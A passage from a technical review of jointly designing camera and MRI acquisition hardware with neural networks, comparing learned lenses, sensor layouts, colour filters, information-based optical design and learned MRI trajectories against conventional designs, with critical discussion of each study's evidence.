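The digits gained most because they always sit in the middle of the picture. In street scenes, the learned layout kept more detail around the horizon and slightly more at the left and right edges, where people, poles and fences stand on the pavement, and less on the road and in the sky. The learned layout's advantage nearly vanished at the highest resolution. Going from 257 by 129 to 513 by 257 uniform pixels raised the mIoU by 0.13, four times as much as learning the layout did at the lower resolution. Sommerhoff and colleagues report one score for each set-up, without the spread between training runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

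The simulation also favours small pixels, because it has no noise. In the 8 by 8 layout for faces, the central pixels have about half the area of uniform ones, so in a real sensor they would collect about half the light. Shot noise would then be about 40% larger relative to the signal. The gradient-free method of Yan and colleagues does model noise. On photographs from Waymo's cars, it selected pixels 2.8 micrometres wide under normal noise and 4.5 micrometres wide when the noise was ten times as strong.

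### Sensors that can look around

A fixed layout relies on the important objects staying in the same part of the picture. Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen removed this requirement in *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* (2016) by letting the sensor move. They wanted to know why the eye sees sharply only in a small central region, the fovea. They estimated that the human retina takes about 300,000 distinct samples, which would cover only 5 by 5 degrees if all were as dense as those in the fovea.

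Their model has 144 sampling points, each of which averages a patch of the picture, and they begin as a uniform 12 by 12 grid. A network takes four glimpses at a 100 by 100 pixel picture, moving the grid each time, and has to identify a digit that can lie anywhere in the picture among up to 20 fragments of other digits. The loss includes the error after every glimpse, which favours finding the digit quickly. Backpropagation adjusts the position and width of each sampling point along with the network's weights.

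Although the digit was equally likely to be anywhere, training produced small, closely spaced points at the centre and larger, sparser ones around them, much like the retina. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Sampling points | Digits of one size | Digits of varying size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform grid | 11.8 | 31.9 |
| Learned layout | 5.1 | 24.4 |
| Learned layout, and the network can zoom | 4.0 | 24.1 |

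When the network could also zoom, the dense centre largely disappeared. Zooming does the same job here, since the model can find the digit with a coarse view and then identify it with a fine one. The best layout therefore depends on what else the camera can do. The dense centre in the 2023 sensor has a different origin, because it reflects where objects usually appear in the training pictures.

Some recent sensors can read a coarse version of the whole picture together with a smaller region at full resolution, and can move that region from frame to frame. *Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (Xiao, Ackermann et al., 2026) trains a policy to choose the region. A detector finds candidate objects in the coarse frames, a motion model predicts where each will be next, and a small network selects one. The vision network that uses the pictures stays frozen, so only the acquisition adapts.

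The experiments compared the policy with two simpler ways of saving pixels, coarser frames and fewer frames. All three methods read an eighth of the pixels for tracking a football and reading text on roads, and a sixteenth for a robot inserting one object into another.

| Task and score | All pixels | Coarser frames | Fewer frames | Chosen region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, overlap with true position | 0.281 | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.283 |
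| Text, share read correctly | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.248 | 0.264 |
| Robot, share of complete insertions | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The football result is the clearest. The ball covers only about 15 pixels at full resolution, so coarser frames nearly erase it. Cropping also removes other objects that could confuse the tracker. A region placed by hand on the ball's true position reached 0.405, well above the score with all pixels. The robot results are weak evidence because 12 successes in 100 trials are hardly distinguishable from 10.

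Xiao and colleagues also tested a sharp region fixed in the centre. It kept 82% of the full-resolution score for the robot, whose gripper is usually in the middle of the picture, but only 3.6% for text and 1.7% for the football. A sharp centre is a good assumption for some cameras and a very bad one for others. The policy has to predict where to look, so it can miss sudden events. But it can correct a bad choice within a few frames, whereas a sensor with the wrong pixel layout has to be replaced.

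### A lens for finding cars and pedestrians

Lens designers often minimise the average spot size, a measure of how wide the PSF is. In *The Differentiable Lens*, Côté, Mannan and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a lens together with an object detector works better than minimising spot size. They used ray tracing to simulate lenses with two, three or four glass elements. Training could change the curvature and spacing of the elements and choose each glass from a catalogue of 65. They rounded each choice to the nearest catalogue glass and used a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding.

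The scenes were 80,000 photographs from the driving collection BDD100K. The table gives the average precision. Without any lens errors, the detector reached 0.341.

| Glass elements | Standard lens, detector trained on sharp pictures | Standard lens, detector retrained for it | Lens and detector trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.146 | 0.303 | 0.320 |
| Three | 0.267 | 0.330 | 0.333 |
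| Four | 0.312 | 0.334 | 0.336 |

Most of the recovery came from retraining the detector, which requires no hardware changes. Learning the lens as well added 0.017 with two elements and at most 0.003 with three or four. In a second test, Côté and colleagues doubled the simulated resolution, which makes the blur larger in proportion to the picture. The gains from learning the lens were 0.031, 0.002 and 0.009 with two, three and four elements, respectively.

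The learned two-element lens traded sharpness near the corners for sharpness in the middle of the picture, where most cars and people appear. Its average spot size rose from 80 to 136 micrometres. Part of the gain in detection may come from better pictures in general, because the PSNR also rose, from 26.6 to 27.6 decibels, which means the standard lens was not the best choice for picture quality. The four-element lens at doubled resolution is better evidence that the best lens for detection differs from the best lens for picture quality, because its PSNR fell by 0.9 decibels while detection improved.

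The detection loss alone was not enough to design a lens because its gradients were too noisy, so Côté and colleagues kept a penalty on spot size in the loss. Without the penalty, the score of the four-element lens at doubled resolution fell from 0.322 to 0.111. An alternative is to freeze the network and train only the lens, as *Task-Driven Lens Design* (2023) tried for classification.

A lens simulated on existing photographs can only add blur to what the original camera left, so Côté and colleagues limited their study to simple lenses that are much worse than that camera. The simulation also treats every object as infinitely distant. It gives all the lenses the same aperture, so training could not trade sharpness for light. The results support joint training for a cheap lens that cannot be sharp everywhere, but they don't show whether it would improve a good lens.

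### The whole camera at once

Khan and Gauch (December 2025) trained the lens, exposure and colour filters of a driving camera together with a segmentation network. They used KITTI-360, a set of street scenes with 58,000 training frames, 2,700 validation frames and 19 object classes. To keep training stable, they froze the lens at first and later updated it with reduced gradients. The loss gives extra weight to the hardest pixels and includes a term that closely follows the mIoU.

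After 50 passes through the data, the camera reached an mIoU of 0.672 with a network of 0.47 million parameters. Khan and Gauch compare this with published scores of 0.540 to 0.681 for four older networks with roughly 42 to 134 million parameters. The comparison is unreliable because the older scores come from the benchmark's public ranking, which weights pixels by confidence, while the new score comes from their own validation.

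The paper also reports a gain of up to 0.068 over a fixed camera, with the largest improvements on thin objects such as poles and on classes that suffer in low light. This would be the best evidence for joint training, but the paper has no table with the fixed camera's score. The evidence for the individual stages consists of example pictures, in which the segmentation becomes cleaner as more stages are trained. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the network's size (under half a million weights or about a million) and speed (28 frames per second or more than 150).

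The simulation also limits what training can learn about exposure. A real camera with a longer exposure collects more photons, which brings out detail in the shadows. The simulated exposure multiplies a finished photograph by a constant, so a shadow that the original camera recorded as black stays black. The photographs also don't record distances, so the simulated blur is the same for near and far objects, unlike a real camera's.

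### One part at a time

*Beyond Bayer* (Khan and Gauch, June 2026) is a more careful test that switches the learned parts on and off separately. It uses a larger segmentation network, SegFormer-B4, and adds ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, darkness, rain and snow. The simulated sensor has a repeating tile of colour filters, 2 by 2 pixels in most versions, and its noise levels are also trainable. The table gives the mIoU, with an asterisk marking scores from an earlier version of the sensor model.

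| Camera | KITTI-360 | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, no simulated sensor | 0.640 | 0.737* |
| Fixed camera with Bayer filters | 0.604 | 0.665* |
| Learned filters | 0.621 | 0.688 |
| Learned filters and noise | 0.623 | 0.685 |
| Learned filters, noise and optics | 0.603 | 0.691* |
| Learned filters and noise, 3 × 3 tile | 0.617 | 0.680 |
| Learned filters and noise, 4 × 4 tile | 0.613 | 0.674 |

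On KITTI-360, simulating a sensor lowers the score by 0.036, and learning the filters recovers about half of that loss. Learning the noise levels adds 0.002, which is too little to interpret from single scores. Even a real gain would be hard to use, because a manufacturer cannot freely choose a sensor's noise levels. Adding learned optics removes the whole gain.

The learned filters ended up almost identical to the Bayer pattern. On a measure of how much the filters in a tile differ, they scored 0.831 and the Bayer pattern scored 0.833. Khan and Gauch attribute the gain to small adjustments in the mixtures and to training the rest of the system through the sensor. But such small changes are a weak explanation for a gain of 0.017, and repeated training runs would be needed to rule out chance.

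The simulation may also have prevented training from finding a more interesting pattern. Each filter has three weights, for red, green and blue, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A pixel without a filter would therefore record the average of the three colours, whereas in a real sensor it would record their sum and so collect far more light. The constraint on the weights thus removes the main advantage of unfiltered pixels, which dominated the pattern that Chakrabarti's training found in 2016.

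Larger tiles did worse on both collections because the simulated filters worked from photographs, which contain only three numbers per pixel. Each filter computes a weighted average of those numbers. If the red, green and blue values are 100, 50 and 20, a filter that takes 49% red and 51% green records 74.5, which adds nothing to what separate red and green filters would record. At most three filters can be independent, and a tile of 2 by 2 pixels already has room for them. A tile of 4 by 4 fills sixteen positions with mixtures of the same three colours, so each mixture appears at fewer positions. The result is therefore weak evidence about real sensors with larger tiles, whose extra filters could pick out parts of the spectrum that the photographs merged.

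### Can blur help a network that labels every pixel?

Khan and Gauch explain the poor result for learned optics with an argument about information. It starts from the fact that a lens cannot amplify any wave pattern in the scene. If the scene and the noise both follow Gaussian statistics, the information that the sensor records about the scene is

I = ½ ∫ log₂(1 + |H(ω)|² S(ω)/N(ω)) dω

Here H(ω) is the fraction of a wave's amplitude that the lens transmits at frequency ω, S is the power of the scene at that frequency, and N is the power of the noise. Blur can only reduce the information that the sensor records. If a pattern has 15 times the power of the noise, the sensor records ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits through a perfect lens. A lens that halves the amplitude leaves a quarter of the power, and the sensor records only 1.1 bits. Segmentation needs the fine patterns that mark the edge of a pole or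 a kerb, and no network can recover them reliably once they are lost in the noise.

This reasoning resembles Theorem 1 of Wang, Chen, Vaidya and Soljačić, which is more useful here because it covers information about the answer as well as the scene. Khan and Gauch argue that learned optics can help classification because labeling a whole picture does not require fine detail. But Theorem 1 applies to classification as well as segmentation, so gains in classification must have other causes, such as a coarse readout, a lens with real flaws, or a network that makes poor use of sharp pictures.

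Two of these causes also matter for driving cameras. The Bayer mosaic is a coarse readout, which the proof does not cover, and nobody can buy the perfect lens used as the reference. Côté and colleagues started from lenses with realistic flaws, which training could redistribute towards the corners of the image, whereas a perfect lens leaves nothing to improve.

The argument also implies only that learned optics cannot outperform a sharp lens, not that they will do worse. Training could have left the lens sharp, and the score on KITTI-360 should then have stayed near 0.623. Its fall to 0.603 suggests that gradient descent settled on a worse lens than it could have. The training procedure may be at fault, since the gradients for the lens have to pass through everything behind it.

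On ACDC, the camera with learned optics scored highest among the simulated cameras, at 0.691. Khan and Gauch call this comparison "directional only" because they had corrected the sensor model between the runs. Their gain of 0.023 from learned filters on ACDC should be read with the same caution, because it compares a new run with an old fixed camera. In two old runs that can be compared with each other, training the optics, filters and noise together beat the fixed camera by 0.025 on ACDC but was 0.001 worse on KITTI-360. Joint training may therefore help more in bad weather and at night, but these runs do not separate the effect of the optics from that of the filters.

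### Filters learned from full spectra

Two materials that reflect light differently can look identical in a photograph, because red, green and blue filters each merge a wide band of wavelengths. Learning which wavelengths are worth separating requires scenes with more than three channels. *Learnable Quantum Efficiency Filters for Urban Hyperspectral Segmentation* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets of street scenes from hyperspectral cameras, which record 15 to 128 narrow bands for every pixel.

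One study trained three, five or seven simulated filters together with a segmentation network. Each filter is a smooth curve over wavelength, built from one or more bell curves with trainable position, width, height and skew. Penalties in the loss favour a single main peak in each filter, keep the filters apart, and stop them from becoming narrower or wider than a plausible real filter. These constraints are an inductive bias taken from physics, and they leave little to learn, since three filters with one peak each have only 12 trainable parameters.

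The table gives the mIoU, averaged over six segmentation networks and the three filter counts. Shah and colleagues compared their filters with standard statistical methods for reducing the number of bands and with other trainable layers that ignore physical limits.

| Collection | Bands | Pictures | Statistical methods | Other trainable layers | Smooth filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyKo | 15, from 470 to 630 nm | 163 | 0.563 | 0.576 | 0.588 |
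| HSI-Drive | 25, from 600 to 975 nm | 752 | 0.595 | 0.584 | 0.600 |
| Hyperspectral City | 128, from 450 to 950 nm | 1,330 | 0.494 | 0.497 | 0.505 |

The smooth filters had the highest average score of the three groups on every dataset, but the margins were small, and networks that received all the original bands averaged higher still. On HyKo, one of the six statistical methods did much worse than the others and lowered that group's average. With three filters, the best version of the smooth filters scored 0.595 on HyKo, and the best rival scored 0.591. All runs used the same random seed, so the results show variation between networks but not the effect of randomness in training.

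The learned filter shapes are more convincing evidence than the performance margins. Shah and colleagues trained filters on HyKo with two different segmentation networks. With both, one filter moved from about 510 to about 490 nanometres, and the final curves were similar. The filters therefore seem to depend more on the scenes than on the network, which matters if a sensor has to outlast several generations of software.

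A manufacturer could not simply copy these filters onto a chip. In the simulation, every pixel has a reading from every filter, while an ordinary sensor would have to spread the filters over a mosaic and lose spatial detail. The software also rescales each filter so that its peak is 1, and the simulation adds no noise to account for the light a narrow filter would block. The comparisons with other ways of reducing the spectrum, and with the full spectrum, do not show how the filters would perform against the red, green and blue filters of an ordinary camera.

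## Direct comparisons of joint and separate design

Most of the experiments so far compare a jointly trained system with a conventional one, such as a Bayer sensor or evenly spaced k-space lines. If the jointly trained system performs better, the conventional acquisition was not the best for the task, but joint training may not have been necessary. Joint training takes a lot of memory and can stop at a poor local minimum, so some groups design the optics with gradients but without a task network, or optimize them through a trained network with frozen weights.

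### Measuring information without a task network

In *Information-Driven Design of Imaging Systems*, Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2025) optimize the optics without a task network. Their method, Information-Driven Encoder Analysis Learning (IDEAL), adjusts the optics to raise the mutual information between the object and the measurement. They argue that a network's score depends on the quality of both the measurement and the network, so a bad score could mean that the information never reached the sensor or that the network failed to use it.

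They estimate

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a quantity is, and Y is the noisy measurement. X stood for the object in earlier formulas, but here it is the image that would reach the sensor without noise. The same object always produces the same noise-free image, so information about that image is also information about the object. H(Y) measures all the variation in the measurements and H(Y|X) measures the part caused by noise, so the difference between them is the variation that comes from the objects.

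In the two-pixel example, pixel 2 has variance 4 and the detector adds noise of variance 1, so the readings have variance 5. A bell curve of variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v) bits, which is 3.21 bits for the readings and 2.05 bits for the noise. The difference, 1.16 bits, is the information that a reading of pixel 2 gives about the object.

In a real camera, the noise term comes from physics. Noise is usually independent from pixel to pixel, so the software can add up the noise entropies of individual pixels. Photon noise depends on the noise-free image, which the camera never records, but Pinkard and colleagues got accurate estimates from noisy readings alone at light levels down to about 20 photons per pixel.

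H(Y) has to be estimated from data. The software fits a probability model to between 1,000 and 10,000 small patches of the measurements, then calculates how improbable held-out patches are under the model. An imperfect model makes real measurements seem more improbable than they are, so the estimates of H(Y) and of the information can only be too high. The quickest models are Gaussian, which means they assume that the measurements follow a bell curve in many dimensions. The most accurate is PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. It takes about 100 seconds to fit, compared with a tenth of a second for an ordinary Gaussian model. PixelCNN is used only to model the measurements, not to reconstruct or classify anything.

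### Four fields and one design test

To check the estimates, Pinkard and colleagues compared three designs in each of four fields. One field was lensless imaging, in which a mask or diffuser near the sensor replaces the lens and software computes the picture.

| Field | Designs compared | Decoder | What they scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photography | Bayer, random and learned filter mosaics | Neural network | Quality of the colour picture |
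| Radio astronomy | Three sets of four telescopes | Iterative reconstruction | Accuracy of a black hole image |
| Lensless imaging | Lens, random array of tiny lenses, diffuser | Classical deblurring filter | Quality of the picture |
| Microscopy | Three kinds of LED illumination | Neural network | Prediction of protein levels in cells |

In all four fields, designs with more estimated information also had better scores. This is unlikely to be luck, since guessing would put three designs in the right order only one time in six. The test is still coarse, because it compares designs as different as a diffuser and a lens, while an optimiser has to distinguish between designs that are almost the same.

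In a 2026 article, also titled *Information-driven design of imaging systems*, Pinkard and colleagues tested IDEAL as a design method more narrowly, on colour filters. Starting from a random mosaic, IDEAL reached the same information and reconstruction quality as joint optimisation. This shows a match in picture quality for one component, not across all four fields.

### A microscope in 25 minutes

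Each change to the optics changes the measurements, so the probability model has to change too. The first version of IDEAL computes gradients through the fitting of that model, which takes a lot of memory and rules out PixelCNN, because fitting PixelCNN is a long training run in itself. Markley, Pinkard and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Information-Driven Optical Design with Interchanging Optimization*, alternate between two steps instead:

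1. Simulate measurements with the current optics and fit the probability model to them.
2. Freeze the model and adjust the optics to raise the estimated information.

This variant, IDEAL-IO, ignores how a change in the optics would alter the fitted model. Markley and colleagues justify the shortcut by observing that the effect is small. The shortcut should also work for a mathematical reason. A well-fitted model is already at the minimum of its own error, so a slight change in its parameters makes almost no difference to the entropy estimate.

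For a flat lens with 6.2 million trainable heights, IDEAL-IO took about 120 seconds and used 7.9 gigabytes of memory, while the original took 360 seconds and used 44.2 gigabytes. Both produced a design close to a Fresnel zone plate, the flat counterpart of an ordinary lens, as expected for a single focal plane.

The comparison with joint training used a simulated microscope that records a volume of fluorescent tissue in one picture. An array of tiny lenses encodes the depth, and a network reconstructs the volume. Markley and colleagues first trained the array and the network together on images of mouse lungs. At the start, middle and end of this training, they froze the optics, trained a new reconstruction network and estimated the information. The information rose as the reconstruction error fell.

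Designing the array with IDEAL-IO alone took about 25 minutes on one graphics processor. Joint training took about two hours and needed special techniques to fit into memory. The two designs had comparable information and reconstruction error, and both used four tiny lenses that focus at different depths.

Two different objectives led to similar arrays, which is better evidence than the trend over three points of a single training run. The 25 minutes cover only the optics, so the finished microscope still needs a reconstruction network. However, an engineer can use any network and replace it later without redesigning the array. *Designing lensless imaging systems to maximize information capture* (2025) makes the same point about lensless cameras. Using PixelCNN, each lensless design took up to two hours and 5 gigabytes.

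### When a higher estimate is not more information

Because the estimate is an upper bound, a design can raise it either by capturing more information or by producing measurements that the probability model describes badly.

Suppose the noise has variance 1 and a pixel under design A reads either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The reading reveals which of the two occurred, so it provides 1 bit of information. A Gaussian model uses only the variance of the readings, which is 26, and overestimates the information as ½ log₂ 26 = 2.35 bits. Under design B, the signal is Gaussian with variance 9, so the model's estimate of 1.66 bits is correct. An optimiser using the Gaussian model would therefore choose A, although B provides more information.

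Markley and colleagues found this kind of error in simulated lensless cameras. They designed one camera with a Gaussian model and one with PixelCNN, then used PixelCNN to estimate the information in new measurements. For small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, whose measurements are close to Gaussian, the two designs captured 0.283 and 0.264 bits per pixel. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, whose measurements are mostly dark with a few bright strokes, the PixelCNN design captured 0.473 bits per pixel and the Gaussian design 0.208. The size of the practical gain is unknown, because PixelCNN was used both to design the better camera and to evaluate it, and no images were reconstructed.

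Designing for information also builds in assumptions from the training scenes. According to *Information optimal phase mask design for lensless imaging*, the best lensless designs depend strongly on the objects, and the overlap between copies of the scene varies with how much of the scene is empty. A camera designed for sparse fluorescent cells would therefore be a poor choice for landscapes, even though it was not designed for a particular task.

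### Freezing the network and training the lens

*Task-Driven Lens Design* optimises a lens for a vision task without training the network. In the version published in 2026, Yang, Fu, Nie and Heidrich froze the 26 million weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and used its loss to adjust only the lens. They argue that training a lens's few dozen parameters alongside millions of network weights makes the optimisation unstable, and that a fixed network gives steadier gradients.

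They simulated plastic lenses with two, three or four elements, starting from random shapes and training for about 3,000 steps. For each number of elements they also made three conventional lenses. The same software designed one to minimise the average spot size, and experienced engineers designed the other two in a commercial program. Joint training started from the best conventional lens and adjusted the lens and the classifier together. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, which was 75.63% with sharp pictures.

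| Lens elements | Best conventional lens | Lens and network trained together | Only the lens trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 68.54 | 69.55 | 70.08 |
| Three | 70.04 | 71.94 | 73.40 |
| Four | 72.27 | 73.44 | 73.61 |

Joint training from flat surfaces did not converge at any size. Starting from a good lens, it converged, but its accuracy was 0.2 to 1.5 points below the frozen-network result. Joint training could have reached the lens-only solution by leaving the network's weights unchanged, so its lower accuracy probably comes from the search rather than from any disadvantage of adapting the network. Yang and colleagues think it got stuck near the conventional lens. They tried only these two starting points, but starting from the finished task-driven lens would have shown whether adapting the network improves accuracy further.

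The margin over conventional lenses needs a similar correction, because the classifier was not trained on images blurred by those lenses. In the driving experiments by Côté and colleagues, retraining the detector recovered most of the performance lost to a poor lens. Yang and colleagues came closest to such retraining when they trained a separate image restoration network for each lens. The margin over the best conventional lens then shrank from 1.5, 3.4 and 1.3 points to 0.8, 1.1 and 0.6 points, respectively.

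The classifier worked better with a PSF that had a sharp peak and long, faint tails. The ordinary root-mean-square spot size penalises this shape because it squares each ray's distance from the centre. If nine rays in ten land 1 micrometre from the centre and the tenth lands 30 micrometres away, the spot size is 9.5 micrometres. If every ray lands 8 micrometres away, it is 8 micrometres. The second lens has the better score, but it smears each point over several of the sensor's 1.8-micrometre pixels, while the first keeps edges crisp and adds a slight haze.

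Some of the gain may have little to do with classification. Among the three-element lenses, the task-driven one also had the highest PSNR before restoration, so the conventional designs were not the best available even for image quality. The task-driven two-element lens is a clearer case of task-specific design, because it had the highest accuracy in its group but the lowest PSNR (19.5 dB, against 22.4 to 23.7 dB for the others).

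A lens usually stays in use longer than the software that processes its images, so Yang and colleagues also tested the lenses with other classifiers. With a vision transformer of 304 million weights, accuracy was still 0.6 to 1.8 points higher with the task-driven lenses than with the best conventional ones. Simulated manufacturing errors reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points with the task-driven lenses and by 1.2 to 3.8 points with the conventional lenses.

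Next, they designed three-element lenses for three other tasks, each with its own frozen network. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Task | Lens designed for small spots | Lens designed for classification | Lens designed for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 70.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Object detection | 35.5 | 40.8 | 42.6 |
| Segmentation | 36.1 | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| Matching pictures to captions | 54.4 | 68.2 | 70.4 |

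On each of the other tasks, the lens designed for classification achieved 73% to 86% of the gain from a lens designed for that task. These networks all work on everyday photographs and rely on edges and texture, which probably explains why they favour similar optics.

Freezing the network has a drawback that these experiments could not reveal. A classifier trained on photographs gives useful gradients only for measurements that look roughly like photographs, so it would be of little help in designing a lensless camera. In MRI, where the measurements look less like photographs, the adaptive sampler of Yin and colleagues gave worse images when its reconstruction network stayed fixed.

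### Information about the object or about the answer

The two-pixel example shows how IDEAL could fail. Reading pixel 2 gives 1.16 bits of information about the object and reading pixel 1 gives only 0.58, so an information-driven design would read pixel 2. But pixel 2 gives no information about the class, while pixel 1 gives 0.085 of the 1 bit needed to identify it.

The conflict takes a more realistic form when a coarse detector folds two frequencies together. In the earlier example, blocking the irrelevant high frequency made the classifier more accurate but lowered the information about the object from 1.32 bits to 0.58, so IDEAL would keep the plain lens.

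Information about the object sets an upper limit on information about the class, by the data-processing inequality, but raising that limit need not help the classifier. Markley and colleagues acknowledge that their objective might favour regions that vary a lot but don't matter for classification or detection, where the relevant information may occupy a small part of the scene.

The two comparisons of information-based design with joint training, one for colour filters and one for a microscope, both scored reconstruction, for which information about the whole object is the natural goal. Of the four fields in which Pinkard and colleagues ranked existing designs, only microscopy had a narrower target, the protein levels in a cell. Information estimates ranked the three illuminations correctly for that target, which counts in favour of a general objective. But protein levels may affect much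 of a cell's appearance, so the result may not carry over to tasks that depend on a small detail, such as finding a tear in a knee scan.

A general objective also requires no labels, which are scarce for rare diseases. It suits cameras whose future uses are unknown and scans that might reveal something other than what they were ordered to check.

The obvious fix is to maximise information about the class, I(C; Y), which Wang, Chen, Vaidya and Soljačić use in their analysis of classification. Pinkard and colleagues also discuss task-specific information. Estimating I(C; Y) with IDEAL's approach would mean fitting one probability model to all measurements and another to each class, then subtracting the average entropy within classes from the overall entropy. For pixel 1, the overall entropy is 2.63 bits and the average within classes is 2.55 bits, so an error of a few hundredths of a bit in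 either would be a large fraction of the 0.08-bit difference.

A classifier offers an easier route, which EMRT took to rank MRI masks, and it leads back to joint training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the average of −log₂ of the probability they give to the correct class. It never underestimates the uncertainty left after the measurement, so

I(C; Y) ≥ H(C) − loss

With two equally common classes, H(C) is 1 bit, so a cross-entropy loss of 0.9 bits means that the measurement contains at least 0.1 bits of information about the class. Training the optics and a classifier together on cross-entropy therefore maximises a lower bound on the class information, whereas IDEAL maximises an upper bound on the object information. Joint training can underestimate the class information if the classifier is poor, and IDEAL can overestimate the object information if its probability model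 is poor.

This also explains why joint training and IDEAL gave similar results for the microscope. When the task is to reconstruct the object, both objectives reward much the same information.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares IDEAL with joint training on a narrow task. A fair test would use the same simulated optics, scenes and noise to compare designs based on object information, a frozen network, joint training and conventional methods. It would then train a new network for each finished design, so that no design benefits from the network used to create it. It would also repeat each method from several starting points, because joint training in the lens experiments depended heavily on the starting point.

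Wang, Chen, Vaidya and Soljačić simulated a detector that records 16 numbers, and it would be a suitable test bed because a jointly trained mask beats a focusing lens on handwritten digits in that setup. If a mask designed for object information did as well as the jointly trained one, the case for joint training would be weak even for classification. Judging by the folded-frequency example, it would probably do worse, because it would be optimized to keep the fine detail that varies between examples of the same digit. A frozen network is harder to include, because it must first learn to classify from 16 numbers, and whatever optics produced its training data would bias the comparison.

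## Built cameras and real scans

A design that wins a fair comparison in simulation may not work once built. A simulated lens has exactly the shape chosen in training, and a simulated scanner follows the planned path exactly, but real lenses and scanners only come close. The resulting drop in performance is hard to measure because researchers often publish a score for the simulation but only pictures from the hardware.

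### Blood flow in a two-minute scan

*Jointly Learned 3D Non-Cartesian Sampling With Wave Encoding and Reconstruction* (Tang, Jolicoeur and colleagues, 2025) tests a jointly learned MRI scan in simulation and in human volunteers. The scan maps blood flow in the brain with phase-contrast MRI, in which magnetic field gradients shift the signal's phase by an amount that depends on the blood's velocity. The learned scan takes 2.25 minutes, compared with 5.65 minutes for the group's usual scan.

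Each reading crosses k-space in one direction. In wave encoding, the gradients for the other two directions oscillate during the reading, which turns the straight line into a helix. Tang and colleagues trained the position, rotation and radius of 4,385 helices together with the weights of the unrolled network MoDL. The radius could only shrink from its starting value, which kept every helix within the scanner's limits. As a control, they trained a second system that reads straight lines. This second system resembles *AutoSamp* (2023), which learns a two-dimensional sampling pattern together with MoDL.

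The training images came from 36 earlier scans, none of which had fully sampled k-space. Tang and colleagues therefore reconstructed them with compressed sensing and treated the results as ground truth. When they instead used a quicker reconstruction that left gaps in k-space, training moved the samples to where the old scans had measured, so the system copied the old sampling pattern instead of finding a better one.

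They then ran the learned scans on a flow phantom, a block of gel containing three tubes connected to a pump, and on 12 healthy volunteers. For comparison, they also ran the usual radial-spoke scan, at full length and in a shortened version. The last row of the table uses 20 measurements along an unbranched stretch of the carotid artery. The flow should be the same at all of them, so any variation is error.

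| Measurement | Ultrasound probe | Learned helices | Learned straight lines | Short radial scan | Long radial scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom, first small tube (L/min) | 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.180 | 0.171 |
| Phantom, second small tube (L/min) | 0.15 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.154 |
| Phantom, large tube (L/min) | 1.83 | 1.838 | 1.834 | 1.818 | 1.838 |
| Volunteers, variation along the artery | not measured | 6.6% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

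In the small tubes, measurements with the learned helices were within about 1% of the probe's, while those from the short radial scan were 6 to 7% too high. In the volunteers, the learned helices matched the consistency of a scan two and a half times as long, but the short radial scan was almost as consistent. The two methods differed more clearly in blood velocity at individual pixels, which the short radial scan underestimated by about 6% and the learned helices by about 3%, compared with the long scan.

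The comparison between helices and straight lines isolates the benefit of the helix, because training and reconstruction were otherwise the same. The comparison with the short radial scan is less informative, because only the learned scans used a neural network for reconstruction. Scanning the helices at their starting positions, with a network trained for them, would have shown how much the learned positions contributed. The volunteers were healthy and aged 23 to 38, so the test does not show whether the scan would reveal a narrowed or blocked vessel.

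On real scans, an early version of the network that processed the real and imaginary parts of the signal separately produced stripes resembling the phase image. Tang and colleagues suspect that the phase in these scans differed from the phase in the training data, which was unusually flat. They switched to a network that handles complex numbers directly and trained it with random phase variations and extra noise.

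The main text gives no simulated score for the learned scans, so it is unknown how much quality is lost between simulation and scanner. *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* makes a direct comparison for a scan whose sampling was not learned. It shows reconstructions of one healthy volunteer from scans with data deleted afterwards and from scans that were actually faster. The images look similar, but the paper presents this only as a test of feasibility.

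Radhakrishna and Ciuciu (2023) tested their learned trajectories only on archived scans. They left new scans to future work and warned that real sequences could further limit the trajectories and give a weaker signal.

### Where the scanner really samples

A scanner does not follow its planned path exactly. Changing a gradient induces electrical currents, called eddy currents, in the surrounding metal, and these oppose the change. The gradient therefore lags behind its commanded value, and each reading comes from a slightly different point in k-space than the one the software uses.

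In Tang and colleagues' scan, the path crosses one grid spacing of k-space in about 14 microseconds, so a lag of 2 microseconds would shift each reading by a seventh of a spacing. If the path is a straight line, every reading shifts by the same amount in the same direction, and the brightness of the image doesn't change. On a curve, the direction of the shift keeps changing, which blurs the image. Learned paths are often curved, so they are more vulnerable to lag than ordinary scans.

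Researchers can measure the path a scanner actually takes through k-space. *Optimizing full 3D SPARKLING trajectories for high-resolution T2*-weighted Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2021) describes curved paths that an algorithm designed without a neural network. The researchers ran these paths on a 7-tesla scanner and recorded the magnetic fields with a special camera. On a scale where k-space runs from −1 to 1, the measured path differed from the plan by 0.0016 on average, which is about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring grid points for an image 320 pixels wide.

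Tang and colleagues also measured a helix on their scanner and found that it deviated from the calculated one, partly because of rounding in the gradient commands. They used the measured path in the simulator, scaling and rotating it to obtain all the other helices. This avoids thousands of measurements but assumes that the errors scale and rotate in the same way.

### Lenses for a deep scene

In 2018 Sitzmann and colleagues built the lenses they had optimised to take sharp pictures over a wide range of distances. Their deblurring filter had one trainable setting. *Learning Wavefront Coding for Extended Depth of Field Imaging* later replaced this kind of filter with a convolutional network and trained it together with the optics.

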